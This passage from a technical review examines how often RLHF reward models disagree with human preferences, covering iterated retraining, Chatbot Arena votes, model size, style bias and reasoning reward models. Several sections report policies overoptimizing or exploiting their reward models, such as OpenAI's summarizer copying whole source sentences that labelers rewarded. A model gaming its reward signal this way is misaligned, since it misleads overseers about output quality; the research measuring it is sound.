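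Anthropic's remedy was "iterated online training". It trained the best policy it could, collected comparisons of that policy's responses, added them to the old data, and trained a new reward model and policy from scratch. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic collected data from several policy snapshots at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies, but these also benefited from about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the initial model and another on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy on each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

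More data cannot explain this result, but fresher responses may not be the only cause. Each policy's training prompts came partly from its own set of comparisons, so the prompts differed too. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would make the later labels better. They did not report how often the two reward models agreed with people on the same new responses, so the experiment shows that the mixed data produced a better policy, but not how much that data reduced mismatch.

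Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with labels from a reference judge, which keeps label quality constant. In each of four rounds, they collected 1,000 new comparisons and restarted the policy from its supervised version. Training the reward model on only the newest comparisons gave better policies than the first round had, with the same amount of data. Training it on all the comparisons collected so far worked better still. Most of their methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

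## Llama 2, 2023: retraining the reward model as the policy improves

Anthropic retrained its assistant about once a week on new human comparisons. Meta did much the same on a larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, a family of openly released chat models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on these models, does not measure how much accuracy the reward model loses as the policy changes. Meta's later work on chat characters does measure this. In that work, retraining the reward model on new comparisons raised its agreement with people by 12 to 17 percentage points, but the gain lasted only until the next batch of responses.

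### Fourteen weekly batches

Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 comparisons to nearly 250,000, totaling 1.4 million. As the batches arrived, Meta trained better reward models and used them to train five successive versions of the policy. It collected comparisons of the latest versions' responses because, it writes, reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution".

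The two responses in each pair came from different variants of the model. Meta also sampled from both the new and previous versions to check that the new one was better. A reward model could therefore have gained some accuracy by recognizing the newer version's style.

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and pooled them. This set mixes responses from early and late policies, and Meta gives one accuracy for the whole set instead of one for each policy. We therefore cannot calculate an agreement gap or tell how well an old reward model judged a newer policy's responses. Meta cites earlier research for the claim that accuracy quickly degrades.

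### Clear preferences and close ones

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows how often each agreed with annotators on its own test set.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
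| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Overall, the reward models disagreed with people on 36.8% of helpfulness comparisons and 35.5% of safety comparisons. If the four ratings had been equally common, these rates would have been 34.1% and 27.1%, so close pairs must be overrepresented in both test sets.

The helpfulness reward model agreed with people 72.0% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries, more often than on Meta's own held-out comparisons. Unfamiliar responses probably don't explain the lower accuracy on Meta's data, because the model had trained on all of Meta's other helpfulness comparisons. Meta's pairs may have been closer in quality, or its labels noisier.

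When three annotators compared the finished Llama 2-Chat models with rival models, their agreement with each other ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was lowest when the two models were about evenly matched.

Meta argues that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the policy. To raise it, Meta added a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

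A larger margin pushes the reward model to score the two responses further apart. The margins ranged from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". With them, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs, fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest pairs, and rose by only 0.4 points overall.

### How the mismatch rate can rise with the same reward model

As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good responses. Meta reports that the share of close pairs increased dramatically over the 14 batches, while the share of clear ones fell. We can use the accuracies in the table to estimate how much this shift alone could raise the mismatch rate.

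Suppose that 30% of pairs in an early batch are rated significantly better, 30% better, 25% slightly better and 15% negligibly better. The helpfulness reward model's agreement rate would be

$$0.30 \times 80.7 + 0.30 \times 67.5 + 0.25 \times 60.9 + 0.15 \times 54.7 = 67.9\%$$

Now suppose the shares in a late batch are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the reward model is as accurate as before on each kind of pair.

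| Batch | Mismatch rate, helpfulness | Mismatch rate, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Early, mostly clear pairs | 32.1% | 24.1% |
| Late, mostly close pairs | 38.3% | 33.5% |

With these invented shares, the mismatch rate rises by 6 points for helpfulness and 9 for safety. The increases are similar in size to the 7-point falls in agreement for Reddit summaries and for Anthropic's assistant.

New comparisons would do little to reduce an increase of this kind. Researchers could check whether the reward model has become worse by comparing its accuracy on old and new pairs with the same rating. This comparison is imperfect, because annotators who have grown used to good responses may call a smaller difference "significantly better".

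### More parameters or more comparisons

Meta also trained reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the data as it accumulated. *Llama 2* plots their accuracy but describes it only in general terms. Larger reward models were more accurate with a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when all the available data had been used. Meta concluded that more annotation would improve accuracy further. On Stack Exchange answers, however, agreement with people was about the same for all three sizes.

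The chart does not show how much of the benefit came from more comparisons and how much from newer ones, because each batch added both. If Meta used the pooled test set throughout, the early reward models were tested on responses from policies that did not exist when their training data was collected.

To check whether the policy was exploiting its reward models, Meta also scored the policy's responses with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and Meta suggests that regularly updating its reward models may have helped. But Meta's models were also trained partly on public datasets, so they may have shared some errors with the general model.

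### OpenAI's comparison of old and fresh labels

OpenAI had compared the two approaches four years earlier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. In the offline condition, all 60,000 human labels were for the original model's summaries. In the online condition, labelers judged the current policy's summaries as it trained, and OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. Labeling was fastest at the start of training, with three-quarters of the additional labels due by the halfway point.

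Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) Each test used 1,024 texts, so sampling error does not explain the advantage, but differences between training runs might explain part of it. On Reddit, for example, a policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000.

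Fresh labels made no clear difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because 5,000 labels were already enough for these tasks.

The online summaries were also seriously flawed because the policy copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues think some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. Continuous collection made label quality harder to monitor, and OpenAI did not catch the problem. Retraining can make a reward model agree more with its labelers, but the model will also learn their shortcuts.

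Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. Anthropic and Meta later used much the same approach.

### How much agreement retraining restores

Neither OpenAI's comparison nor *Llama 2* reports the agreement rate before and after retraining. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports it for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, either in existing conversations or in their own live ones. Meta trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on all the data available at each of four dates in late 2024. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with annotators on each new batch, before and after Meta added that batch to the training data.

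| New batch | Existing conversations, before → after | Live conversations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% → 72.5% | 51.0% → 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% → 74.2% | 54.6% → 66.9% |

The September reward model had agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from its own batch of existing conversations. Less than a month later its agreement gap was 15 points, and on live conversations it did no better than a coin toss. Retraining removed the gap on existing conversations without making the reward model noticeably worse on older batches. (These comparisons assume that the test pairs were kept out of training, as is usual.)

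The improvement did not carry over to the next batch. On November's existing conversations, the October reward model scored 55.7% and the September one 55.8%, even though the October model had an extra month of data. This fits the argument from Ackermann and colleagues that more comparisons of old responses help only up to a point.

Changes in the policy may not be the only cause of these gaps. Some responses came from a pool of policies, others were rewrites produced with special prompts, and the product was also changing. If annotators liked the rewrites from a new prompt, a reward model could gain a lot of accuracy just by learning to recognize them.

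The choice of test labels can also hide an improvement. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% when the test included every pair and used one randomly chosen label for each.

Regular retraining did not prevent overoptimization either. The reward model's win rate for version 12 of the policy was 70.7% on conversations from users but only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta released this version to some users, their depth of engagement was 2.9% lower than with the previous version. Meta has since treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

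### Fresh labels from a reference judge

Experiments with a reference judge can more cheaply vary how recent the labels are. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model at about 9 billion parameters and varied when and how they collected up to 200,000 labels. Retraining the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 labels gave much better policies than labeling only the starting policy's responses. Their most efficient method updated both models after every 64 labels and requested labels for the responses on which an ensemble of small networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the policy trained using 200,000 labels on the starting policy's responses.

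Much of that tenfold saving may come from the choice of pairs, so it does not measure how much freshness alone helps. Asghari and colleagues report win rates rather than how often the reward model agreed with the judge.

When Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained reward models, those with 160 million parameters consistently led to better policies than those with 70 million. But policies that had already been overoptimized often failed to recover when they continued training with a new reward model, while policies restarted from the supervised version improved.

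### Retraining without new human labels

Because new labels are expensive, some researchers adapt the reward model using only the policy's responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) had a trained policy write ten responses to each instruction and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, they assumed a response from it was better than one from another group, and added the pair to the reward model's training data. They then trained a new policy with the updated reward model.

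People preferred the new policy's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With 805 instructions, the margin of error on this difference is nearly 5 points if we treat the two tests as independent. In a second variant, Lang and colleagues trained the reward model to form similar representations of different responses to the same instruction, and the win rate was 56.5%. They do not report whether either reward model agreed with people more often. The first method relies on the most common answer being the best one, so if the policy keeps making the same mistake, the reward model will learn to prefer it.

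*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses after each pass of PPO. The policy improved faster on a test of when to comply with a request and when to refuse. Huang and colleagues' method, which uses the policy's hidden states, raised reward model accuracy from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. They measured this on a fixed public test set, so the result does not show that the reward model agrees more with people about the policy's own new responses.

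Retraining a model on its own judgments can fail. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators trained on scores from their own built-in verifier. When the verifier stayed frozen, the correlation between its rankings and those of an external panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the verifier on its own labels raised the correlation only briefly, to peaks of 0.50 after the first update and 0.19 after the fourth.

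## Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 to 2026: mismatch on responses from leading models

The experiments described so far mostly tested reward models on one team's policies, while votes from Chatbot Arena cover many developers' models. On votes from 2024, the best reward model of that year disagreed with users on 33% of pairs, and the best from 2025 disagreed on 20 to 23%. A 2026 test on other Arena votes found mismatch rates from 12.5% to 43%, depending on the reward model and the subject.

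### How a vote arises

An Arena user enters a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and sees the models' names only after voting.

Hired annotators usually judge responses to other people's prompts under written instructions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a guideline for each pair of responses and required them to look up factual claims and have code run before judging. Arena users have no such protocol, and although they know what they wanted from the answer, they may not notice a mistake in it.

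Only one person votes on each pair, so the votes cannot show how often two people would agree. The two responses in each pair also come from different models, so a reward model can get many pairs right by recognizing the stronger model's style.

### The 2024 benchmark

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark built from 16,038 votes. The answers come from 20 of the strongest and most popular models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Frick and colleagues favored models already trained with RLHF because they expected those models' answers to be harder for reward models to judge. Just over half the prompts are in English.

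The accuracy figures leave out ties. Frick and colleagues do not say how many there were, but we can work it out for some languages because only certain totals fit the published percentages. The German figures, for example, imply that 350 of 568 votes had a winner. Across German, Korean and Japanese, 36% of votes had no winner. If that holds for the whole set, about 10,000 pairs had a winner, and the margin of error on a mismatch rate is just under one percentage point.

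Leaving out ties lowers the mismatch rate. Counting half of the tied pairs as mismatches would raise it from 33.4% to about 39%, nearly the same as the rate on Stack Exchange answers.

The table shows mismatch rates for seven of the 13 reward models and for a simple baseline that appears to pick the longer answer.

| Reward model | All pairs | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | English | Other languages | User preferred the shorter answer |
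|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 33.4% | 33.6% | 33.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 44.2% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 34.1% | 46.0% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 37.1% | 36.1% | 38.6% | 36.5% | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 38.9% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 39.0% | 38.4% | 39.6% | 40.7% | 36.9% | 47.6% |
| Length baseline | 40.2% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 93.9% |
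| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 40.7% | 40.9% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 38.4% | 37.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.3% | 44.8% | 41.6% | 45.5% |

Prompt difficulty made little difference. The reward models were not consistently worse outside English, and both Athene models were slightly better there. Response length mattered much more. Five of the 13 reward models disagreed with users more often than the length baseline did. One of them, Nemotron, had the lowest mismatch rate of all when users preferred the shorter answer, so its poor overall result may be partly because it favors long answers less than users do.

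General-purpose language models did about as well as the best reward models. GPT-4o disagreed with users on 32.3% of pairs when asked to compare the two answers.

The benchmark also has pairs of responses from the same policy, labeled by answer keys and program tests instead of people. Four policies each wrote 32 responses to questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Given one right and one wrong response, Athene-RM-70B preferred the right one 69% of the time and Athene-RM-8B 62%. All 13 reward models were worse at telling right from wrong responses when GPT-4o-mini wrote them than when the smaller Gemma-2-9b-it did. Responses from better policies may therefore be harder to judge even when the labels don't depend on taste. However, each policy answered a different sample of questions, which may also have contributed to the difference.

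### Do users prefer policies trained on more accurate reward models?

Frick and colleagues then trained a policy with each of nine reward models, changing only the reward model between runs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the reward model's top-scoring response with another drawn at random from its ranking. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

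Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing these policies with three unmodified Llama models. An estimated 6,120 people voted, at least half of them only once, so no small group could dominate the result.

| Reward model | Parameters | Mismatch rate | Correlation with users' ranking of the 20 models | Rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70B | 33.4% | 0.93 | 1216 |
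| Athene-RM-8B | 8B | 35.4% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7B | 38.0% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8B | 40.9% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8B | 39.4% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 37.6% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27B | 43.4% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20B | 39.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340B | 40.7% | 0.86 | 1172 |

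The starting policy's rating was 1178, and each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. On Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, the best policy's 38-point lead means users would prefer its answer to the starting policy's about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the human votes predicts the trained policy's rating better than their other measures. From the table, we can calculate a correlation of 0.71 between agreement rate and rating, but with only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which four of the benchmark's creators helped develop.

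A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. But they compared many combinations of measures and categories on the same nine policies, so the highest correlation is probably inflated.

How well a reward model ranked the 20 models barely predicted how well it trained a policy. Of all the reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B produced the ranking closest to users' own, but it disagreed with users most often on individual pairs. Its errors must have largely canceled out across thousands of comparisons, which would not help it choose between a single policy's responses in training.

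All nine policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and were trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses. The link with accuracy could differ with PPO, where the policy generates new responses during training.

### Newer reward models on the same votes

Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on 26 million preference pairs, selected from public datasets using human labels, language models and earlier reward models. Their 8-billion-parameter model, based on Llama 3.1, disagreed with Arena users on 22.7% of the benchmark's pairs. An experimental version disagreed on 20.2%. It was also trained on pairs that the selection process had discarded, with their preference labels reversed.

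These results also help locate the agreement ceiling, the highest rate at which a reward model could agree with users. Frick and colleagues argue that a large, varied set of votes reduces the effect of noise in individual labels. Such a set makes the measured rate more precise but does not raise the ceiling. If a newer reward model can agree with users on 77.3% of pairs, the ceiling cannot be much lower, so at least ten points of Athene-RM-70B's 33.4% mismatch rate were avoidable. This inference would fail if the newer model had trained on some of the test votes or close copies.

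Some recent reward models do worse. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on the messages people wrote after receiving an answer, instead of on preference pairs. For example, a user who points out an error is probably dissatisfied, while one who asks a related question may be satisfied. A language model sorted these messages by level of satisfaction, which gave 186,000 rated responses for training. The resulting reward models disagreed with Arena users on 38.4% of pairs at 4 billion parameters and 37.5% at 8 billion. This is about the same as many 2024 models, even though the training data came from real users.

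### A test on other Arena votes

The benchmark's answers come from models more than two years old. *DualEval* (June 2026) checked two reward models against a different set of votes, again excluding ties. One is Arena's proprietary model, built on Qwen-3-32B and trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from the same series as the Llama-based model above. The last row of the table combines the four subjects.

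| Subject | Pairs | Mismatch, proprietary model | Mismatch, public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 12.5% | 29.2% |
| Other specialist subjects | 200 | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 25.8% | 40.4% |
| All | 891 | 24.7% | 38.1% |

The public model's mismatch rate was nearly nine points higher here than on the 2024 benchmark, where it was 29.4%. The margin of error is a little over three points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Newer answers may be harder to judge, but the prompts also differ. *DualEval* used a language model to select prompts by subject, and it does not state which models wrote the answers that users compared. The increase therefore doesn't isolate the effect of better policies.

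Arena's own model had a much lower mismatch rate on these pairs. It has four times as many parameters as the public model, but its training data also differs and may better reflect what Arena users like.

The two reward models ranked newer language models very differently. Both scored answers from 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the three specialist areas, rankings based on the proprietary model's scores had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with Arena's public leaderboards, compared with only 0.25 to 0.54 for the public model. The public model's errors on individual pairs did not cancel out, unlike those of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in 2024.

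### What published reward models show about size

Across the 13 reward models in the 2024 benchmark, the correlation between agreement with users and the logarithm of model size is 0.19. Without Nemotron, the largest model, it is 0.47. This is too few models to establish whether larger reward models agree with users more.

Comparing reward models from the same developer removes some of the differences other than size. Athene-RM-70B disagreed with users less often than Athene-RM-8B, by 2.0 percentage points overall. This is about 0.6 points per doubling in size, close to the half a point in Anthropic's formula for its assistant. The larger model's advantage was 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and between 1.6 and 2.4 points in the other prompt categories. But the InternLM2 reward model with 20 billion parameters had a mismatch rate a point higher than the one with 7 billion, and the policy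 trained with the larger model had a rating 31 points lower.

Differences in training can easily outweigh an effect of this size. In the 2024 results, Skywork's 27B model had a mismatch rate almost six points higher than its 8B model's. With the next version of each, the 27B model's rate fell seven points to 36.4%, below the 8B model's 37.8%.

The base model also affects the mismatch rate. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same 26 million pairs, and the one based on Llama 3.1 had a mismatch rate 6.7 percentage points lower than the one based on Qwen3. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, disagreed with users 34.7% of the time, slightly less than two older 70-billion-parameter reward models, at 35.8%.

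Published reward models differ in more than size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. Developers may spend more effort on data for their largest models, which would make size look more useful than it is. Among the Qwen3 reward models, which Liu and colleagues trained on the same data, mismatch fell steadily from 34.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 29.4% at 8 billion.

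## Reward models of different sizes, 2025 and 2026: where size helps

Several teams have trained reward models of different sizes on the same data to isolate the effect of size. In their results on text, size helps most when one of the two responses contains a mistake, and much less with predicting which response people like.

### Mistakes and preferences

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. They started from Qwen2.5 models, used the same learning rate and batch size for all three, and trained on each pair once. They treated the answer with more votes as the better one, counting acceptance by the asker as an extra vote. Lu and colleagues had also used Stack Exchange answers, but at most 100,000 pairs.

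The researchers then measured the loss on 12 tests from other sources. The creators of some tests had deliberately made one response in each pair worse, for example by inserting a factual error or answering a different question. The loss on these pairs fell steadily at all three sizes as training went on, and larger models did better.

Another six tests used questions with correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. Answer keys or program tests supplied most of the labels, and policies such as GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote many of the responses. Training did not improve the 1.5B model on any of the six. The 7B model improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72B model improved on all six.

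The remaining tests measured preferences, using votes from Chatbot Arena users, the judgments of trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset), and GPT-4's choices with some human checking (the helpfulness part of the RMB benchmark). More training data did not reduce the loss on any of these tests at any model size, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

Loss can't be converted directly into a mismatch rate, but Wang and colleagues also report accuracy for 7B and 72B reward models fine-tuned on three smaller preference datasets. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the 72B model was than the 7B model when neither had first trained on the forum answers.

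| Test | Source of the labels | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | Users | +0.2 | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| RMB helpfulness | GPT-4, with human checks | +3.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | Answer key | +6.8 | +6.6 | +11.0 |
| MATH | Answer key | −1.1 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| OffsetBias (planted flaws) | The test's creators | +12.5 | +11.5 | +9.6 |

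Making reward models ten times larger raised their agreement with Arena users by about one point on average, compared with eight points on MMLU-Pro and eleven on OffsetBias. The Arena test has roughly 10,000 pairs with a winner. If the smaller and larger models choose differently on a fifth of those pairs, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the smallest of the three Arena gains could be due to chance but the largest could not. The three gains come to between 0.05 and 0.6 points per doubling in size, compared with about half a point per doubling from Anthropic's formula for its 2022 assistant.

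The MATH row shows that size does not always help, even on questions with a correct answer. When both models trained on the forum answers before fine-tuning, the 72B model's advantage grew to between 2.6 and 4.9 points on MATH and to between 1.7 and 2.9 points on Arena votes. A larger model may need more data before its size helps.

Even so, the best of these 72B models disagreed with Arena users on 31.7% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for the 8B Skywork model that Liu and colleagues trained on selected pairs. Choosing the training pairs well therefore seems to have mattered far more than having nine times as many parameters.

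### Is style the reason?

Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference tests favor style, and that style influences their reward models less as the models get larger. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, the models' predictions followed answer length more closely than people's votes did. This difference shrank with more data and larger models. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the better answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Nearly all later improvement came from pairs in which the better answer was shorter. In OpenAI's Reddit experiment, too, the larger reward model chose the longer summary slightly less often than the smaller model did.

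If Arena users like long answers with many headings, a reward model that stops favoring them will lose some agreement with users, even if it judges the content better. To separate the two effects, the researchers added a correction for style:

$$R = \alpha\,(r_A - r_B) + \beta \cdot Z$$

Here $r_A - r_B$ is the usual difference in scores, and $Z$ lists the differences between the responses in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen to best predict the labels on the test. Every reward model's score is therefore combined with the same information about style, so any remaining difference between models should come from how well their scores predict the labels.

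With this correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on Arena votes and HelpSteer2, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's choices. Style hardly affected the labels of HelpSteer2's annotators, who worked under strict guidelines.

The fine-tuned models' accuracies allow a rough check of how much style explains. Without the forum data, correcting for style changes the 72B model's gains on Arena votes from 0.2, 1.2 and 2.1 points to 1.4, 1.9 and 2.0, raising the average from 1.2 to 1.8. Style therefore hides some of the benefit of size, but the benefit is small even after the correction. The correction also doesn't explain why training on more forum answers failed to help, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

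Overconfidence can raise the loss without changing which responses a reward model picks, but it probably explains little of that puzzle. The loss did not improve even with the style correction, whose weight $\alpha$ rescales the scores and so removes most of this effect. Suppose, for example, that a reward model agrees with 65% of the labels on a noisy test. If every score difference is 0.62, which is the right level of confidence for that accuracy, the average loss is 0.65. If every difference is 2, the model is overconfident and the loss rises to 0.83.

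Some of the mismatches are mistakes by users. One Arena user asked for a proof or disproof that, for integers, if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user preferred a faulty proof to a correct counterexample. The reward model scored the proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which counts as a mismatch. Wang and colleagues picked this example to make their point and do not estimate how common such votes are.

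Whether a larger reward model appears to help can also depend on the judge's instructions. The researchers had their 7B and 72B reward models each pick the best of 256 responses from a small policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and language models judged the picks. The 72B model picked shorter responses. It clearly won on Arena-Hard, where the judge was told to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, where the judge was told only to choose the best response from a human perspective, the two sizes were hard to tell apart until the researchers adjusted for length.

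For a developer who wants to match users, the mismatch rate after style correction measures something different from the raw rate. Users may really want longer answers with more headings, in which case a reward model that ignores this predicts their preferences wrongly. But if they choose such answers only because they look thorough, the mismatch may be welcome. The votes alone don't show which is true.

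### Reward models that reason first

The reward models above output only a number. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained generative reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The model first classifies the request. If the request needs reasoning, as in mathematics or coding, the model solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. For other requests, it writes a list of weighted criteria and judges the responses by them. When comparing two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, one version gave accuracy a weight of 40% and marked down the answer that listed symptoms not typical of the disease.

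Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the examples, and OpenAI's o3 corrected the quarter or so that reached the wrong verdict. The second stage used reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for any other. All three sizes used the same data, but the larger models had a lower learning rate.

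| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| RM-Bench | 70.2% | 76.1% | 79.1% |
| – mathematics | 67.0% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| – coding | 54.6% | 60.6% | 66.8% |
| – chat | 66.6% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| RMB | 66.4% | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Average of the three benchmarks | 73.9% | 77.8% | 81.2% |

The average rises by 3.3 points per doubling in size, several times the gain on Arena votes. But these tests mostly measure how well models detect errors. RM-Bench takes its labels from correct answers and inserted errors, and part of RewardBench consists of pairs in which one response has a planted flaw. RMB comes closest to testing preference, but its main annotator was GPT-4. The table is good evidence that larger reasoning models find more mistakes, but it doesn't show how often they disagree with people.

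Some gains also level off after 14B. On RM-Bench's chat questions, where the task is to spot an inserted factual error, the 32B model did no better than the 14B one, although with only 129 questions a modest gain could easily be missed. In a second series, which started from models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, the average score rose by 10.4 points from 7B to 14B but by only 1.9 from 14B to 32B.

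Chen and colleagues contrast their results with those of reward models that output only a score. Among these, InternLM2's 7B model and Skywork's 8B model did better than their 20B and 27B counterparts, and Chen and colleagues conclude that size brought no advantage there. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the InternLM2 models are practically tied, averaging 73.9% for the 7B and 73.6% for the 20B, and the larger one was ahead on two of the three benchmarks. Skywork's gap is wider, at 77.5% and 73.8%, but its 8B model is based on Llama and its 27B model on Gemma, so they differ in more than size. In both cases, most of the larger model's deficit came from RMB.

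So it remains uncertain whether size helps because the models reason. Researchers could test this by training score-only models of several sizes on the same pairs. Chen and colleagues did train a 32B version that gives only its verdict, without reasoning. It averaged 77.4%, almost the same as the 14B model that reasons. Reasoning therefore helped about as much as doubling the size, but without verdict-only versions at 7B and 14B, we cannot tell whether it also increases the gain from size.

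Larger models were not always more accurate on *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li's test of contrasting tastes, either. Among models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, the most accurate had 8 billion and output only a score. But the models also differed in their training, and the test's labels did not come from people.

### A small reward model with an example to follow

Giving a reward model more information may improve it with less compute than making it larger. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called POLAR, which gives the reward model a reference response, an example of a good answer, alongside the response it scores.

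POLAR first trains the reward model to recognize whether two texts came from the same policy. One policy continues a piece of text twice, giving $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a second policy continues it once, giving $B_1$. The loss, for a given starting text, is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B_1)\big)$$

The loss is low when the reward model scores two continuations by the same policy as a better match than two by different policies. This requires no human labels, so the researchers could generate a huge training set. They used 184 policies, including 78 snapshots of one model from different points in its training, and trained the largest reward model on 3.6 trillion tokens.

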